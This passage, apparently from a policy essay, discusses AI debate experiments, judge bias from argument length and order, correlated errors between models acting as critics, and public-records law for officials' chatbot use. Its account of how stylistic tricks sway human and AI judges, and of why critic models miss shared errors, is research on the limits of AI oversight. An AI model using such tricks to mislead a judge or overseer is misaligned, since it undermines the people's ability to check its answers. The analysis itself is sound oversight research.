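In the story experiment, skill at persuasion favoured the truth, and the program that verified quotations probably helped. But style can also help whichever side uses it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) describes debates about detective stories in which one model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to use an early anchor, faulty logic, jargon or sheer length, without changing the evidence in the story.

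The 369 participants shifted towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side accused the right person. The true effect could plausibly be between about 3 and 14 points, and the experiment was too small to show which of the four tricks worked. The researchers kept only rewritten speeches that changed the verdict of at least one AI model, so ordinary padding and jargon may have less effect. A shift of this size would not change the outcome of most cases, but it could decide close ones.

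Length can be a problem for AI judges too. In early runs of the mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, and the critic soon won almost every exchange by writing more. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, though they also kept the critic from explaining complicated mistakes.

A judge without a view of his own may be the easiest to mislead. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that models arguing for true and false claims were equally persuasive to people with low confidence in their answers. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only when the person was already confident of the truth, and the judge in the wall case was not.

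### How far a better advocate sways a model deciding legal cases

The parties could also bring their own AI advocates, and an insurer can afford a better one than a homeowner can. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how much a better advocate would matter if a model decided the case. They took 15 appeals on which real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of every appeal. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model with different settings, then read one argument from each side and picked a winner. Three of the four models that wrote arguments also served as judges.

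Each advocate argued for a random side, so if skill made no difference, each should have won half the time. Instead, the strongest advocate beat the weakest from 63% to more than 90% of the time, depending on which model judged. Averaged over all pairs, the stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time.

Some of this influence is proper. Courts hear argument because a good lawyer may find a point the judge would have missed, and these appeals had no agreed right answer. To separate substance from style, Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a copy of itself that had also read a summary of the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won slightly more often in all eight comparisons. Legal substance therefore made some difference, but the test doesn't show how much of the stronger advocates' advantage came from it.

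It is harder to defend letting the order of the arguments influence the result. When the researchers swapped the order of the two sides without changing the arguments, between 11% and 58% of the results changed, depending on the judging model. The model whose results changed most was also the one that the strongest advocate swayed least, mainly because it could not tell good arguments from bad ones. Being hard to persuade is therefore not enough reason for a court to choose a model.

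The researchers also gave the models an argument for only one side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, on its higher reasoning setting, changed its answer in 11% of cases when it read the argument in a new chat, and in 55% when the chat also contained its earlier answer. GPT-5.1, by contrast, changed its answer less often when it could see its earlier one. A judge who tests advice by typing an objection into the same chat may therefore learn more about how that model behaves than about the case.

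*Silicon Formalism* (2026) cites a more favourable result. In a 2025 experiment, GPT-4o accurately predicted the outcomes of real cases from the facts and model-written arguments for both sides. But predicting what courts do is easier than deciding well, and the cases were not selected for being hard.

A court could remove the richer party's advantage by having two copies of the same model argue the two sides, as most debate experiments do. But the copies would probably have the same gaps in knowledge.

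### How many errors two models share

Suppose an AI adviser is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, and a critic misses 20% of its mistakes. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong and the critic misses 20 of them, or 2% of all answers. If the adviser and critic are built on the same model, the critic may be prone to the same errors. If it misses 80% of the adviser's mistakes, 80 wrong answers go undetected, or 8% of all answers. The critic's overall error rate could be the same in both cases.

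Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that covers the cases in between. If the two models answer separately, with error rates *a* and *b*, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the share of questions that both get wrong is

*ab* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*)).

With error rates of 10% and 20%, the first part of the formula is 2% and the square root is 12%, so a correlation of 0.5 gives the 8% above. The researchers also measured correlations between real models by reading their internal activity for signs of whether they treated a claim as true. With one method, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family, such as two versions of Llama, and 0.26 for models from different families. The table shows what the formula gives for these correlations.

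| Critic | Critic's error rate | Correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 20% | 0 | 2.0% |
| Different family | 20% | 0.26 | 5.1% |
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 6.3% |
| Shares most of the adviser's errors | 20% | 0.50 | 8.0% |
| Same family, but more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |

Choosing a critic from a different model family lowers the share of false claims that both models accept by only about one percentage point, and choosing a more accurate critic from the same family helps more. Gorbett and colleagues found that same-family pairs both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for mixed pairs. A second method reversed the order, with 8.4% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for mixed pairs.

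A judge can catch some shared errors by asking both models the question and its opposite, since a model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one of them. The researchers estimate that this exposes between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accept in their written answers. It can't expose the rest, because in those cases at least one model's wrong answers are consistent with each other.

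*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also found that models resemble each other. It compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. So as models become more accurate, a second model may catch a smaller share of the mistakes that remain.

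Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. By a standard formula, that makes the nine models equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent voters would almost never be unanimously wrong. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so a few of the "errors" may be reasonable readings.

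There are also questions that every model gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17 (5.2%). A vote among those models, or a debate that ends by adopting one of their answers, could therefore have scored at most 94.8%. The bottle contract, on which nearly every run gave the same wrong price, looks like a legal example of this.

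A debater has to argue for its assigned answer even if it would have chosen another, so it is less likely than an ordinary reviewer to leave a shared mistake unchallenged. But it may argue badly for the true answer if it doesn't know the fact that makes that answer true.

### Whether a second model finds more mistakes

Experiments with AI reviewers are somewhat more favorable to mixing models. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap model from another company was no better than the original.

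The reviewers also differ in how often they object to correct work. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that reviewed its own answers rejected 35% of the correct ones. It raised 6.6 objections for each useful correction, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from another model family, and only the outside reviewer improved accuracy significantly. A judge who had to read six or seven objections to find a good one would probably stop reading them, so the number of objections per useful correction matters as much as the number of errors found.

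The results of these experiments are more consistent with those on shared errors than they seem. Using a different model may help, but that model's ability matters at least as much. Even the best pair in Song's experiment missed more than 40% of the planted errors.

### What a court could use now

A judge who has an AI answer on a disputed point could get a counter-argument before relying on it:

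1. Open a new chat with a different company's model that is at least as capable as the first.
2. Ask for the strongest case for the opposite answer, in about 150 words, with a source or a passage from the record for each factual claim.
3. Check the quotations, and discard any claim whose source doesn't exist.
4. Send both sides the two prompts and the two answers before ruling, with a few days to reply.

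Each step addresses a problem seen in the experiments. A new chat keeps the first answer from influencing the second, the word limit keeps either model from winning by writing more, and quotations gave the judges in the story experiment evidence they could rely on. Nobody has tested the whole procedure in a court, but it takes only a few minutes, and the parties can correct its errors.

In the wall case, the judge would have asked a second model to argue that wet clay can push over a garden wall within days. A capable model would very likely have mentioned poor drainage, since that is one of the main causes. The judge would then have known to ask about the drain. The model couldn't have told him that this drain was blocked, so he would still have needed to hear from the homeowner or her engineer. The counter-argument would help most if the homeowner had no lawyer, because it would give her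 a specific point to confirm.

The procedure should be limited to disputed points that could change the result. A model told to argue the opposite will do so even when the first answer is plainly right, and some readers will believe it. In the COVID-19 experiment, debates moved some people from right answers to wrong ones.

Courts should not yet let a model read such a debate and choose the winner. In the legal experiment, changing the order of the same arguments changed at least one result in nine, even with the steadiest models, and a losing party could fairly ask for a rerun in the other order. If a court wants a model's view of two briefs, it should run the model with the briefs in both orders and ignore the answer if the results differ. Matching results would rule out an effect of order in that case, but they wouldn't show that the better argument had won.

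## Decisions with no opposing party: ministers, agencies and security cases

A judge can send an AI answer to both sides for comment, but many government decisions have no opposing parties. Suppose a housing minister asks a chatbot how long waterlogged clay takes to push over a wall. The answer is years, so she drafts a regulation letting insurers treat every collapsed garden wall as slow deterioration. The answer then harms thousands of homeowners who have no case before her.

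American law mostly allows officials to make broad policy decisions without hearing each person affected. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court refused individual hearings to Denver property owners after the state raised valuations across the city by 40%. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that so many people can't all have a hearing, and that they are protected by their power over those who make the rule. That power works slowly, and only if voters know what the officials did.

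Unlike a judge, a minister is also not confined to a fixed record. She may take advice from colleagues, lobbyists or relatives, so asking a chatbot in private usually breaks no rule. Urgency and secrecy further weaken the comparison with a court. A decision due in an hour leaves no time for written replies, and an intelligence service may have good reason to withhold a file from the person it concerns.

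### What two politicians asked

In January 2025 someone requested the entire ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who had said publicly that he used it. His department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), refused (*Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history*, 2025). A second request, limited to his use as a minister, succeeded. DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven questions. He asked which podcasts to appear on and which had the most listeners, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, what digital inclusion means (twice), and how to explain antimatter and quantum physics.

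Most of these questions resemble looking things up, but the one about small businesses is closer to policy. ChatGPT listed ten causes without a source, then offered solutions he hadn't asked for, including government grants and collaboration with technology companies. A civil servant might have written the same list, but ChatGPT's maker sells AI and could benefit from such advice. The released copy has no dates or model version, so a reader can't match the answer to any later decision or ask the same model again.

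Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, said in an interview that August that he consulted AI tools quite often for a second opinion, with questions such as "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" (Danh, 2025, *AI in government?*). When critics objected, his spokesperson replied that "sensitive information is not used" (UNN, *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*). That addresses leaks but not influence, since an AI's answer to a question about pensions can change a policy even if the question contains no secrets.

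### What longer logs and a lawsuit revealed

Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in Georgia, released much fuller logs. For Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), the reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 requests to over 120 local governments. Some governments refused, and a handful sent screenshots. Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, handed over all 1,974 of his ChatGPT sessions.

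Spell gave ChatGPT another county's proposed rules for data centres and asked for a Kingsland version. ChatGPT wrote and edited most of the ordinance, including its standards for water and noise. The council passed it 3–0, and one member praised the work while admitting they didn't know who had put it together. A council is supposed to scrutinise what its staff propose, but these members didn't know that AI had done much of the drafting. In local lawmaking, the nearest thing to an opposing party is a public hearing. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Spell did not hold the hearing state law required when a landowner then sought to rezone about 700 acres.

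Sometimes an opponent appears after the decision. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US agency that funds scholarship, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office, had chosen which grants to cancel. The grant holders sued, and the lead DOGE investigators admitted under questioning that they had used ChatGPT in their search, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. CBS News reports that staff also acknowledged that they had not examined the applications.

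McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, ruled that the cancellations violated constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. Using ChatGPT was not itself the violation. The judge also refused to let the government blame ChatGPT for the discrimination, comparing that excuse to a comedian's line, "The devil made me do it", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case.

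Unlike Kingsland's residents, the grant holders could question officials under oath through a lawsuit, *The Authors Guild v. NEH* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2026). They also got a court order for documents the government had withheld as privileged. But the final ruling came on 7 May 2026, a week after the end of the year one professor's $60,000 grant was meant to cover.

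### Whether the logs are public records

Without a lawsuit, people usually have to rely on public records laws to see AI advice, and authorities disagree about how those laws apply to AI. No court had published a decision on officials' chats with AI by September 2026, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026). The guidance and rulings so far come from regulators, archivists and lawyers.

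The UK's information regulator, the ICO, takes the broadest view. Its *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* says that prompts and answers from official work are subject to FOI law, and that an authority that receives a request must search the AI tool if it keeps past conversations. Being wrong does not make an answer exempt. The UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* reads North Carolina's law the same way.

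Kentucky's Attorney General, by contrast, let the Louisville mayor's office withhold ChatGPT chats that a reporter had requested. The decision, *25-ORD-365* (2025), treated the prompts as an employee's notes and the answers as preliminary drafts, because city policy required a person to review everything ChatGPT produced. *"Preliminary" by Policy?*, a commentary on the ruling, calls its principles sound and notes that the ruling depends on that policy. But almost any careful government will adopt such a policy, and could then keep nearly every chat secret.

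The Kentucky Attorney General also rejected the argument that a chat is correspondence with an outsider, calling ChatGPT a software tool. That description favours secrecy for officials, and would do the same for judges who want to consult models in private, though a tool that recommends a policy does more than a notepad.

Pennsylvania's records office largely sided with the governor in a similar dispute in February 2026, according to WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited* (2026). The state released one chat, in which an employee asked about an article on housing reform. Some of the answer resembled the governor's new housing plan. His administration said that the chat "did not meaningfully influence decision-making" and that the plan therefore needed no AI label. This may be true, since the overlapping ideas are common among housing advocates, but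 nobody outside the administration can check it.

| Authority | Position on officials' AI chats |
|---|---|
| UK information regulator | Open to requests, subject to the usual exemptions |
| North Carolina lawyers' guidance | Prompts and answers both fall under the records law |
| Kentucky Attorney General | Exempt as notes and drafts, given Louisville's review policy |
| Pennsylvania records office | Largely exempt, though an agency must justify each refusal |
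| US National Archives | Whether agencies must keep them depends on how they use them |

The last row concerns keeping logs, which has to come before releasing them. The National Archives covers this in a memo, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) dates to 21 August 2026. Under the memo, using AI doesn't by itself create a federal record. An agency should consider, among other things, whether it relied on the material in a decision and whether staff circulated it. A chat that only sits on ChatGPT's servers may not count as a record.

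Even a chat that counts as a record may be only an "intermediary" one if an official used it to produce a later document. The agency can then destroy the chat once that document exists, so the advice behind a memo could be gone before anybody reads the memo. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies that fail to create records of their AI use insulate their decisions from oversight.

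### Privacy for frank advice

Governments usually defend secrecy here with the deliberative process privilege, which protects internal advice and discussion before a decision. They argue that secrecy keeps advice candid, because officials who expect their advice to appear in a newspaper will write something safer or give it only orally, and ministers will hear fewer objections.

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development has used this privilege to withhold over 100 documents about how its DOGE team used AI to pick regulations to change or remove. Lauren Harper, of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, reports that there is no apparent precedent for applying the privilege to AI prompts. The group that requested the documents has sued, according to Democracy Forward's *Administration is Violating Public's Right to Know How AI is Being Used*.

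The argument that disclosure discourages candour applies only to the person typing, because a chatbot's answers don't become more guarded when they will be published. An official should feel free to ask "What would happen if we closed half the regional offices?", but publishing the question that afternoon would cause panic. If every prompt became public at once, some officials, like some judges, might avoid using AI or hide their use of it.

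Under the deliberative process privilege, American courts generally let agencies withhold opinions and proposals, but not facts that can be separated from them. The answer about clay is a claim of fact, so the housing minister could release it without revealing which policies she was considering. A request to rank three options is deliberation, and she could reasonably keep it private for a while. Since 2016, the privilege has not covered federal records that are at least 25 years old when somebody requests them, but that is far too long to wait for the records behind a bad rule on garden walls.

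### Outside contacts and outside committees

US agencies have their own rules about private contacts, and the strictest cover formal proceedings, which resemble trials. Under 5 U.S.C. 557(d), an interested person outside the agency may not privately discuss the merits with the officials deciding the case. If someone does, the agency must put the communication on the public record. A chatbot probably isn't an "interested person", unless perhaps its maker has a stake in the case. Section 556(e) fits better. When a decision rests on a material fact that isn't in the evidence, a party who asks in time may try to prove the contrary. As with judicial notice, the party must first know that the decision rests on that fact.

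Most regulations come from informal rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes written comments and then issues the rule. In two decisions, the federal appeals court in Washington took different views of private contacts during that process.

*Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977) concerned limits on the films and sport that pay-television channels could show. Companies on several sides had lobbied the Federal Communications Commission in private. The court held that officials should refuse such talks once a proposal is published and put any that occur on the public file. Otherwise nobody else can respond to what was said, and a court reviewing the rule sees only part of what shaped it.

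In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), environmentalists challenged limits on pollution from coal-fired power stations. After the comment period ended, environmental officials had met industry representatives, a powerful senator and President Carter. The court upheld the rule and refused to impose a general ban on private contacts. It did not require a record of the meeting with the president, but it did require the facts supporting the rule to be on the public record. The judges recognised that a president could still privately persuade an agency to choose a different rule that the same facts supported.

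Courts later narrowed *Home Box Office*, and *Costle* is closer to the law today. *Costle* is also the better guide for AI advice, because it doesn't depend on whether a chatbot is a person. Under *Costle*, the minister could keep her chat private but could not base the regulation on the chatbot's answer. She would have to publish evidence that wet clay takes years to push over a wall, and engineers would reply that this isn't true when a drain is blocked. An AI model can still sway the choice between two rules that the evidence supports equally well, which is a weakness the judges recognised.

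Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, when a federal agency sets up or uses an outside committee for advice, the members' views must be fairly balanced, meetings must generally be open, and the public can usually read the papers. The Act almost certainly doesn't apply when one AI model advises one official, because the model is not a committee.

The reasons for the Federal Advisory Committee Act apply surprisingly well to AI models. Congress wanted to stop both special interests and the appointing official from improperly influencing a committee's advice. Both dangers exist with a model, because its answers may favour its developer and tend to agree with the user, and an official chooses both the model and the wording of the question. A single human adviser can have the same faults and isn't covered by the Act, but one model can advise dozens of departments at once.

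Applying the Act's procedures, such as balanced panels and public meetings, to every chat would be unreasonable, since some chats are simple factual questions, like Kyle's about antimatter. The procedures make more sense for an AI system that an agency adopts to advise on a whole class of decisions, such as which grants to cancel. The agency could publish the system's standing instructions and let people with opposing interests test it before the agency uses it.

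### Critics appointed to fill the gap

When governments can't let the affected person respond, they sometimes appoint someone else to object. These arrangements differ most in who chooses that person and what that person may read.

| Critic | Who appoints | What the critic sees |
|---|---|---|
| Special advocate in a British closed hearing | The government's senior law officers | The secret evidence, but normally no contact with the affected person after reading it |
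| Outside adviser to the US surveillance court | The court, usually from its own panel | The application and whatever else the court considers relevant |
| Red team, a group told to attack a plan | Usually the head of the organisation | Anything from public information to the full file |
| Devil's advocate, one person told to disagree | The group's leader | Usually what the group sees |

Special advocates are security-cleared lawyers who represent someone's interests in the part of a hearing that person can't attend. They can win, as in 2004, when the Court of Appeal upheld the release of M, a Libyan man the government had detained as a suspected terrorist, and praised the special advocates' work. Two years later, a special advocate who happened to be acting in two cases noticed that the government had given inconsistent accounts of the same false passport in them. A single critic who reads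 many AI logs could spot repeated mistakes in the same way.

Special advocates have been among the harshest critics of the system, and most of them told the government in 2011 that closed hearings are inherently unfair. For example, if an AI summary of intelligence places a man at a meeting in March, his special advocate can challenge the prompt and the sources, but only the man knows that he was in hospital that week, just as only the homeowner's side knew about the drain in the wall case. In *AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords held that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements, must be told enough about the allegations to give their special advocates useful instructions. In such cases, the person should receive at least that much detail about any AI claim that matters.

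The US surveillance court approves secret wiretaps and normally hears only the government. Since 2015 it has had to appoint an outside adviser when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds this inappropriate. In 2018, after hearing from such advisers, the court ruled that the FBI's procedures for searching intercepted messages were inadequate, partly because they didn't ensure that searches about Americans were properly recorded. The appeal court agreed, and the FBI changed the procedures.

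The court appointed no adviser when it considered four applications to wiretap Carter Page, who had advised Donald Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications. An adviser who read only the applications might have missed the omissions too, because the missing facts were in the FBI's files. Likewise, a critic of AI advice needs the material the prompt was based on, because the prompt won't show what its writer left out.

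Red teams have a mixed history. Giving critics full access does little good if the leadership ignores them or chooses them for their conclusions. In Millennium Challenge, an American war game in 2002, a retired general playing the enemy sank much of the US fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships, restricted what he could do next and continued the exercise despite the weakness he had exposed. In 1976 the CIA gave its files on the Soviet Union to Team B, a group of outside experts, most of whom already believed the agency was too complacent. Their estimates of several Soviet weapons programmes proved badly exaggerated.

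The easiest substitute for an opposing party is a devil's advocate, which is what Kristersson gets when he asks whether to think the complete opposite. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth et al., 2001) compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups in which somebody played the part. Those with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions, whether or not the other groups knew what the role-player really thought. Related work by the same team suggested that role-played dissent made people think of more support for the view they already held. Perhaps people find it easier to dismiss someone who doesn't mean it, or to feel that the group has now done its duty to consider other views.

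These were small groups working on one problem, and an assigned critic may still be better than none. AI debate helped people pick the right answers even though the models argued for assigned sides. The two results are compatible because finding a flaw in a claim is a different task from thinking of new options. A prime minister could sensibly use a model to challenge a factual claim, but shouldn't let it replace an adviser who really believes the policy is a mistake.

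### Answering now, later or after a delay

Security law already lets officials act first in urgent cases and face review afterwards. In Britain a judge must normally approve a minister's interception warrant before it takes effect. In an urgent case the minister can act first, but a judge must review the warrant within three working days and can end it. American officials who start emergency surveillance have seven days to apply to the surveillance court. Officials could also act on AI advice before it is reviewed, as long as the log is kept until the review.

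Two invented examples show what each option can do. In the first, heavy rain has damaged a dam, and a minister has an hour to decide whether to evacuate the town below. An aide gives a model the sensor readings and asks how likely the dam is to fail tonight. In the second, the housing minister has a year to write her regulation on garden walls.

| Option | The dam | The insurance regulation |
|---|---|---|
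| Immediate challenge | A duty engineer gets ten minutes with the prompt and answer | The ministry publishes the question and answer with the draft, and takes comments for 12 weeks |
| Sealed log, reviewed later | An outside inspector reads it within 30 days | An auditor reads the exchanges about political options |
| Publication after a delay | After the inquiry, without details useful to an attacker | Remaining exchanges after the regulation takes effect |

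At the dam, ten minutes may be enough for the engineer to notice that the aide pasted in yesterday's readings. Police can start waking the people nearest the river in the meantime, since it is easier to call off an evacuation than to start one late. If even ten minutes is too long, the minister should decide and leave the log for the inspector, whose review will come too late to help this town but can stop the next aide from making the same mistake.

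A sealed log would be a poor substitute for open comment on the regulation. The auditor may know nothing about drains, and insurers might refuse claims for a year before he reads the log. The minister has no urgent reason to keep the answer about clay from the engineers who could correct it. Only her questions about tactics and compromises need to stay private, and only until she decides.

An inspector who can't read every log could read a random sample, but that works much better for routine decisions than for rare ones. Suppose he reads one log in ten. If an agency uses the same faulty prompt in 30 benefit cases, he has about a 96% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9³⁰). If a minister uses it once, to decide about a dam, the chance is 10%. He should therefore sample the routine logs and read every log behind an urgent decision that puts lives or liberty at risk. The ministry should send him those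 logs automatically on the day of the decision, so that nobody involved can choose which ones he sees.
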